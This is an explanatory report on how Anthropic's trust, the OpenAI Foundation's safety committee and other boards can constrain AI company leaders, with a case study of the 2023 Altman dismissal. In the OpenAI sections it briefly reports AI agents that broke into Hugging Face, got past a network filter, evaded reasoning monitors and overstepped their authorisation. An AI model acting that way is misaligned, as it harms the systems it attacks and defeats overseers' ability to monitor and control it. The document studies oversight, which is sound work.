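The Class F share will disappear once most of the founders have left. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, which will serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Investors who bought most of the Class A shares would therefore need more than one annual meeting to replace the directors whom shareholders elect. Most large American companies have abandoned staggered boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic is adopting one largely for that effect, because it worries about AI falling into the wrong hands.

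Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. At the least, no one else would have comparable power, because scattered investors would hold the remaining votes and the business partners' Class N shares would still carry no general vote. How the trustees are chosen would then matter much more than it does today, when seven founders hold a majority of the general vote.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Trust's share. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But almost nobody could enforce those provisions, for the reasons given in the previous section.

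### What the Trust has done

Most of what the Trust has done is appoint directors, and it did so slowly. In late 2023 it could elect one of the five directors. Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, joined the board in 2024. Hastings followed, and then Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops infers that the Trust did because no other seat was open.

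In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced the appointment on 14 April and said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. Kingston had been following whether the Trust would get its promised majority by the deadline of September 2027, and he judged that the promise had "kinda" come true.

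The Trust's majority on the board lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. For at least four months, its appointees held three of the six board seats, and the chief executive could break ties.

Critics also ask why the majority took until 2026. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an earlier charter that tied one stage in the growth of the Trust's power to the date when the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The discussion of the post cites an estimate that the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. Anthropic met its four-year outer deadline with more than a year to spare. But the $6 billion milestone took effect only when the board determined that it had been met, so the directors had some control over when the Trust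 would gain power over them.

There is no public record of the Trust intervening in a safety decision. In February 2026, before directors chosen by the Trust held a majority on the board, Anthropic relaxed its commitment to pause development. The trustees advise the board and the company's leaders, and both this advice and the possibility of losing a seat can influence decisions without the public knowing. The lack of a public clash is therefore weak evidence that the Trust has no influence, but it gives outsiders no reason to think the Trust has much.

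### Too few specialists?

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The recent appointments support him. Cuéllar is a lawyer, Stubbs is an astrophysicist, and the directors come from entertainment, government and medicine. Anthropic has also recruited the economist Ben Bernanke. A board with no AI safety researcher among its independent members will find it harder to question what the company's own researchers tell it.

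The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an AI researcher. The Standard describes the committee's membership but doesn't mention any power to halt a release. OpenAI's equivalent committee has that power.

Anthropic replies that experience of similar decisions counts. Daniela Amodei said Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most regulated industries. A drug company must repeatedly decide whether its evidence of safety is good enough to justify a sale, and must sometimes abandon a product after spending heavily on it. That is better preparation for judging AI releases than most business careers offer. But drug companies also have to convince an outside regulator before they sell anything, and they know much better than AI companies do what a dangerous result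 looks like.

### Secrecy and stability

The oldest complaint is that outsiders cannot check what the Trust can do. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. It concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could act against shareholders' wishes. More than two years later, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, and thought the listing might lead the company to do so.

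The Trust's designers defend it by saying that Anthropic called it an experiment from the beginning and did not offer it as a model for others. This is a fair answer to the complaint that shareholders can change the Trust, but it does little to answer the complaint about secrecy, because people can learn from an experiment only if they know its terms.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, agreed that the company wanted stability, but when asked whether something similar could happen there, she told TheWrap, "Yes, I think we could." If Israel is right, the Trust's directors could not dismiss a chief executive whom investors and staff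 wanted to keep, even to protect safety.

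## How does the OpenAI Foundation control OpenAI, and has it used that control?

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. The committee's chair testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays. But there is no public evidence that the committee, rather than management, made OpenAI's main safety decisions that year. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

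### How investors changed the structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and donations could not pay for the computing power its research came to need. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled directly. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

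New investors asked for better terms as the sums grew. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt if the company did not convert to a more conventional for-profit form within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, led a round of up to $40 billion in 2025 that would have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. The nonprofit could still refuse the conversion, but OpenAI would then have owed $6.6 billion and received up to $20 billion less from the SoftBank round.

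In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. The plan had to satisfy two state attorneys general who supervise charities: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after both offices pressed it to.

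In the October 2025 recapitalisation, the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation and the cap on returns was removed. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, renegotiated its contract at the same time. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services.

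The table shortens a comparison of the three structures made by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission rank above profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and controls safety and security decisions |

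### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI made its promises in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware attached similar conditions to its own decision not to object.

Clause 2 gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, but the word "sole" does not cover removal, and Not For Private Gain describes that power as non-exclusive. If other shareholders could also remove directors, they might remove someone who had delayed a profitable release, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. These rights come with the Foundation's special Class N shares, and only its own board can give them up. Under clause 7, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote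 on directors.

Clause 8's rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. In the hypothetical release decision, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders' $2 billion loss from waiting. They could still count what users lose by waiting, because users are part of humanity. OpenAI has not published a definition of a safety and security issue. Releasing a dangerous model is clearly one, but setting the budget for safety research might not be.

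OpenAI's tax returns used to describe its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the 2024 return dropped the word "safely". The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI that appeared a year after the restructuring, describes this as removing safety from the mission. The change probably has little legal effect, because clause 3 ties the company to the mission stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not in its tax returns. But a director who believes a fast release would benefit humanity most can vote for it without departing from the mission.

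Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safety changes and can halt a release even if it meets the company's own thresholds. Because the SSC is a committee of the Foundation, it has no automatic power over the company, so the memorandum requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must send the contract to Bonta but has not made it public. The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

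Other clauses are meant to keep the Foundation informed and independent. Within a year, at least one director besides the SSC's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The company must lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, and if they disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on whom they owe loyalty to. Outside lawyers and the company's own compliance officer provide the training.

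The attorneys general rely on advance notice and the courts to enforce these promises. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state. Bonta can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense and can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware requires advance notice of significant changes in governance. Neither state set a fine for breaking the promises. An attorney general who objected to a change would still have to persuade a judge, because the notice period does not include a power to veto it.

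### Who decides on a release?

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. Sam Altman or his delegate decides whether a model is safe enough, and the SSC can intervene. Altman sat on the SSC when OpenAI created it in May 2024. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

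It is unclear whether a release needs the SSC's consent or goes ahead unless the SSC objects. The term "approval right" suggests that consent is needed, while the power to "halt" a release suggests that it is not. A committee that is short of information can delay a release by doing nothing if its consent is needed, but otherwise it has to find a reason to object before the launch date.

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Kolter said the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay on two occasions. On many others, its requests for more data before a final review had held up a model. He also said that no one had pushed back. This answers a complaint by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because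 there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. But Kolter's account, as Not For Private Gain (2026) reports it, doesn't establish when the delays occurred or why the committee wanted them. A two-day delay for missing paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay over a dangerous capability.

### Who decided in 2026?

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on safety grounds several times in 2026. The table lists who made each decision, as far as public evidence shows.

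| Decision | Did management or the SSC decide? |
|---|---|
| Pauses in training, July and August | Apparently management. OpenAI's announcements do not mention the SSC |
| Slowing work on GPT-6 Astra, August | Apparently management, under its own safety policy |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Management judged the safeguards sufficient. Whether the SSC approved is not public |
| Pausing work on the most capable models, late September | Not public |
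| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Not public |

The summer pauses followed the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company also required new monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Management therefore accepted delays and extra expense, but OpenAI attributed the decisions only to "we", without specifying who made them. It has separately said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack.

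The events before the attack are more troubling for the SSC. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about these events. Its authority covers model development as well as release, so it could have acted, but only if someone had told it.

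GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because the evidence about its safety was mixed. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking capabilities. It slowed development and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the critical rating, the first the company had given. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still concluded that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model.

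Two days later OpenAI released it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to try. The SSC exists for decisions like this one, where a model meets the company's thresholds but serious doubts remain. It may well have reviewed Astra and agreed with management, but OpenAI does not mention the committee in either of these documents. The company had planned to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level, and Not For Private Gain points out that it had not done so. The SSC therefore had no published standard for critical models that it could use to check management's judgment.

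In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause in work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that the SSC oversees them. This does not establish who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

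Giving up a planned release is good evidence that someone at OpenAI will sacrifice revenue for safety. But if management made that decision, the Foundation's control remains largely untested, because it matters most when management wants to go ahead with a release.

### The same people on both boards

Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, and Altman sits on both. Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only Foundation directors who are not also directors of the company, so any other member of the SSC must also be a company director. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, removing a company director takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would need four votes from people who also sit on the company's board, and who would be voting to remove a colleague or themselves.

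Law professor Ellen Aprill considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have made grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The *OpenAI Report Card*, whose publishers had already complained to Bonta about the boards in May 2026, is much harsher. It argues that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit under this arrangement. On nonprofit control, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent. It also objects to the directors' outside interests. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI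 are worth more than $2 billion.

Five members of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, gave a more detailed assessment in the September 2026 report for Not For Private Gain. They opposed the restructuring but gave OpenAI credit where they could. Of 20 commitments, they rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more. Because so much is secret, "presumed" often means only that nobody outside OpenAI has seen a violation. They saw possible breaches of three commitments: the rule on safety decisions, the resources due to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

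Their most practical criticism is that the SSC consists of part-time directors and has no known staff of its own. When Musk's lawyers asked Taylor whether the nonprofit employed people to do safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Management hires and dismisses the company's safety researchers, so the SSC relies on information from people whose careers depend on management. Keeping the researchers in one place still makes some sense, since the memorandum entitles the Foundation to their help.

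A dispute in October 2026 made this dependence more visible. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three wrote to the SSC, among others, and warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is, staff who are unsure what they may say could become less willing to bring a problem to the committee.

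### Why Christiano joined

Christiano, one of the original trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acted well. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked the world to judge AI developers by results that outsiders can verify.

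He was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement but suspects it was a public relations move. California's wording calls for one "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally in 2025, this might have required an existing director to leave the company's board. Delaware requires only that two Foundation directors stay off the company's board, which is now the case. Whatever the motive, the SSC gained a second member with technical expertise in AI, who had publicly said that developers should slow down where necessary.

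### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he sought tens of billions of dollars in damages and asked the court to reverse the restructuring and remove both men. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to weaken a competitor of Musk's own AI company. After a three-week trial in spring 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The 2025 structure therefore survived, and OpenAI's boards kept the power to choose its leaders.

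OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It submitted confidential listing documents to the US markets regulator in June 2026 but had not settled on a date, according to Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The company later postponed the listing. Brockman has since said he thinks OpenAI will be ready to list in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

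A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, which comes from the Class N shares rather than its 26% stake. OpenAI could sell billions of dollars of ordinary shares without giving the buyers any say in choosing directors. If new investors insisted on a say, the Foundation's board would have to agree, and most of the people voting would also be directors of OpenAI, which would want the money. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers over directors and the SSC's contractual rights would both survive a listing.

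## What happens when a board removes the chief executive?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The directors had the legal right to choose OpenAI's leader, but they could not make the staff work for anyone else or make Microsoft support their choice. In 2021 the French food company Danone removed a chief executive whom the public closely identified with its social mission. Important investors had asked for the removal, and it lasted.

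### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The other three were independent and owned no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors, the smallest possible majority, signed a document dismissing Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

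The board announced its decision on Friday. OpenAI (2023) said the board removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. Brockman lost his board seat and quit the company the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions reports of three more departures, including the director of research.

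Over the weekend Altman and the board discussed his return, while hundreds of employees campaigned for him online. Murati took his side, and Fortune (2023) reports that she moved to rehire him. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff to work under Altman.

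On Monday the staff sent the board a letter threatening to accept Nadella's offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 750 people, nearly everyone at the company, eventually signed. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever also signed and said he "deeply regrets" his role, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that Monday in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

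The board agreed to reinstate Altman on Tuesday 21 November. Under OpenAI's published terms, D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up theirs. Bret Taylor became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and the new directors promised an independent review. The old board therefore won some concessions, but Altman was a director again by March 2024.

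### Why did the board dismiss him?

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, interviewing dozens of people and collecting more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary released by OpenAI, the firm found that the directors had lost trust in Altman. It did not find that they had acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond.

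Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, chose the law firm and oversaw its work. OpenAI never published the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). Both facts are reasons to treat the finding about trust with caution, but later testimony from the people who wanted Altman removed mostly supports it.

Much of that testimony came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. But she described her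 own concerns as entirely about management.

The directors also complained that Altman had not kept them informed. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Field lists other alleged lies or omissions about Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and the company's safety processes.

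The last of these makes it harder to separate trust from safety. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, and lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned him about it under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, one section of the memo accuses Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the "DSB", the board that reviewed models before release. A board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what it is told about safety reviews, even if it has no objection to any particular model.

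But the evidence behind the memo was weak. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked her account with the colleague concerned. He did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He admitted that, in hindsight, he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

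Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The verdict did not settle who was right, because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On the available evidence, the affair is a good test of whether a board can remove a chief executive, but a much weaker test of whether a board would stop a dangerous model.

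### Why the dismissal failed

Nobody outranked OpenAI's directors. Investors could not vote them out, and no court ordered them to reinstate Altman. They agreed to bring him back because the company seemed likely to collapse if they didn't.

Many of the staff owned shares and had been expecting to sell some in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company collapsed, those shares could become worthless. But Sutskever, who had one of the largest stakes, testified that he had not been worried about losing it. He said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

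Nadella's offer made the threat to leave believable. It let the staff move together and keep their colleagues, salaries and access to enormous computing power, all of which an employee who quit alone would have lost. Anyone who stayed behind would have owned shares in a nearly empty company. Once most colleagues had signed, signing was probably the safer choice even for someone who thought Altman should go. The 750 signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many employees thought he was right.

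Microsoft was also then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and no new chief executive could have trained large models for long without its cooperation. This gave Microsoft influence over the settlement although it had no seat on the board. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors for a board under which Altman would return, and that they vetoed at least two. He described this as making suggestions. One of the 14 later joined the board.

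The board weakened its position by explaining so little. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about what Altman had concealed, and he called the dismissal "amateur city". Some employees might have accepted a well-documented case, but the board gave them only a phrase about candour. Sutskever blamed the rush on the directors' inexperience and thought they had received poor legal advice.

The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Warning Microsoft or senior staff in advance would have given Altman time to organise against the decision. But he could still organise against it afterwards, and because of the secrecy, nobody else had heard the board's case by then.

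The board prepared just as badly for its choice of successor. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, so the directors apparently expected her support. According to Toner, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. But the staff would have been much more likely to see the decision as legitimate if Murati had defended it, and Toner said Murati didn't realize how much influence she had. The directors could have discovered this problem before announcing the dismissal by asking Murati whether she would defend it to the staff.

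### Could the board have held out?

The directors could have let the staff leave. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied to the effect that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her view had some legal basis, because a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its purpose, not to its investors. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that, according to Toner, a company lawyer tried to intimidate her by warning that she might breach her fiduciary duty if she did not resign.

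Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but he was sure that this was not such a case. Holding out might also have left the board with authority over a company that no longer mattered. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, Altman would have led largely the same people in building similar systems, and no nonprofit board would have had power over him.

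Fewer employees might have left than signed the letter. Those who left would have had to give up their OpenAI shares, and Microsoft would have had to find work, and perhaps compensation, for hundreds of them. The board gave way within a day or two of receiving the letter, so nobody knows how many would have gone.

### Danone removes a leader with a mission

Emmanuel Faber, chairman and chief executive of the food and drink company Danone, was one of the best-known advocates of running companies for workers, suppliers and the environment as well as shareholders. In June 2020 he persuaded shareholders to make Danone an *entreprise à mission*, a "company with a mission". About 99% approved, according to a New York Times report quoted in Econlib's *Danone and the future of shareholder capitalism*.

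France created this legal form in 2019. A company that adopts it writes a purpose and a set of social and environmental objectives into its articles of association. A separate committee with at least one employee member monitors progress, and an independent body verifies it. These checks are stricter than Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations. But the committee cannot appoint or dismiss the company's leaders, so the form did not protect Faber.

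The pandemic hurt Danone's sales, especially of bottled water, while other large food companies did well. Two investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, pressed the board to replace its chief executive. Together they owned less than 6% of the company, according to The Conversation's *Danone’s CEO has been ousted for being progressive*, so they had to persuade the directors and other shareholders.

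The board first tried to compromise. According to a case study from the business school INSEAD, it announced its unanimous support for Faber and said he would step down as chief executive once it had found a successor. He would stay on as chairman and had promised to keep to his strategy. Afanasieva writes in *Danone CEO exit gives France governance upgrade* that this would have made any new chief executive a lame duck. The critics were not satisfied, and on 14 March 2021, two weeks after backing him, a divided board removed Faber from both posts. Das reports in *Danone Confirms Ousting Of Faber As Chairman And CEO After Activist Pressure* that Gilles Schnepp, a director whom the investors had championed, became chairman immediately. Two senior executives ran the company together until a permanent chief executive arrived in September.

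People still disagree about whether Faber was removed because of the mission. Bluebell said he had failed to balance sustainability with returns to shareholders, and the business school IMD stresses that the fund did not object to his sustainability agenda. The trade publication Just Food mentions rumours of a power struggle on the board and criticism of his management style. In *Homo Faber* (2021), the political scientist Michel Offerlé sees a conflict between reforming managers and shareholders, but also signs of wider changes in capitalism. Whichever account is right, the 99% support for the mission did not protect Faber when the share price fell.

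Danone kept its legal status. Joffre (2021), in *How ousted boss Emmanuel Faber future-proofed Danone’s mission*, expected this to make it hard for Faber's successors to abandon his sustainability policies. FoodNavigator, in *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021), was less sure that sustainability would remain a priority. A mission in a company's articles of association can outlast the leader who put it there, but how seriously the company takes it will depend partly on whom the board appoints next.

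### When does a removal hold?

Both boards had the legal right to do what they did. The table compares the other conditions that seem to have mattered.

| Condition | OpenAI, 2023 | Danone, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The directors stand by their decision | No. Sutskever had changed sides by Monday | Yes, although they were divided |
| A willing successor can take over at once | No. Murati wanted Altman back, and the staff objected when Shear replaced her | Partly. A new chairman and two interim leaders took over, but the search for a permanent one continued |
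| The staff stay | Doubtful. Nearly all threatened to leave | Yes. Faber had limited support among senior managers |
| Investors and key suppliers accept the decision | No. Microsoft supported Altman | Yes. Two investors had demanded it |
| Outsiders can judge the reasons | No. The board gave no examples | Largely. The weak sales and share price were public |

Two cases are too few to establish which condition matters most, and these companies are very different. Danone would have kept its factories and brands if Faber's admirers had resigned, whereas much of OpenAI's value was in the knowledge of people who could leave within weeks. Danone also managed without a permanent successor, which suggests that an interim leader is enough if that person wants the job and the staff will work for them.

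Removing a chief executive for the sake of safety would usually be harder than it was at Danone, where the board was offering investors what they wanted. In the hypothetical release decision, waiting costs shareholders $2 billion. A board that dismissed a chief executive for refusing to wait would be asking investors, business partners and employees with shares to accept that loss. If a founder holds most of the votes for directors, the founder may also be able to replace the board afterwards.

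Better preparation could still make a difference. A board could have outside lawyers investigate before it acts, and could publish specific reasons on the day of the dismissal. Employees would find it much harder to reject a provable charge that the chief executive hid a failed safety test than a general complaint about candour. Contracts with several computing suppliers would also make it harder for one supplier to decide the outcome. OpenAI has had more freedom to arrange such contracts since Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in 2025.

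Succession planning is the easiest of these measures, and it can help a board prepare for a dismissal in secret. If a board names an emergency successor every year, talking to that person does not reveal a plan to dismiss anyone. But the best candidates usually work for the chief executive. When Altman returned, he praised his leadership team, which included Murati, as ready to run OpenAI without him, and said that people judge chief executives by how they "pick and train" possible successors. A board that wants a successor who would defend a dismissal may have to get to know senior staff without going through the chief executive, or look outside the company.

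## What binds leaders where founders or ordinary shareholders hold control?

Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all develop frontier AI, and none of them has a trust or foundation above its board. SpaceX joined this group in February 2026, when it took over Elon Musk's xAI. Founders hold most of the votes at all three companies, so the other shareholders cannot replace the leaders or make them more careful. Courts can hold directors liable who had no system for learning about a central danger, and governments can sue the company, but both usually act only after people have been hurt.

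### How a tenth of the shares can carry half the votes

A founder can sell most of a company and keep control by selling shares with one vote each and retaining shares with ten. Suppose the founder owns 100 ten-vote shares and investors own 900 one-vote shares. The founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%, with a tenth of the stock. Any stake over 9.1% would give the founder a majority. If 45% of the stock carried no vote, as at Alphabet, the founder would need only a little over 5%.

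According to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg controls almost all of the company's ten-vote shares. They give him 3.42 billion of the 5.62 billion votes, although he has only 13.5% of the stock. The table compares him with the founders of the other two companies.

| Company | Founders in control | Share of votes | Share of all stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% |
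| Alphabet, April 2026 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | 6.2%, plus any non-voting shares they own |
| SpaceX, around its June 2026 listing | Elon Musk | More than 82% | Between about 42% and 50% |

Page holds 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Brin holds 25.3% (Alphabet, 2026). Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide. Alphabet pays its employees in non-voting stock, so issuing more of it reduces the founders' share of the profits but not of the votes.

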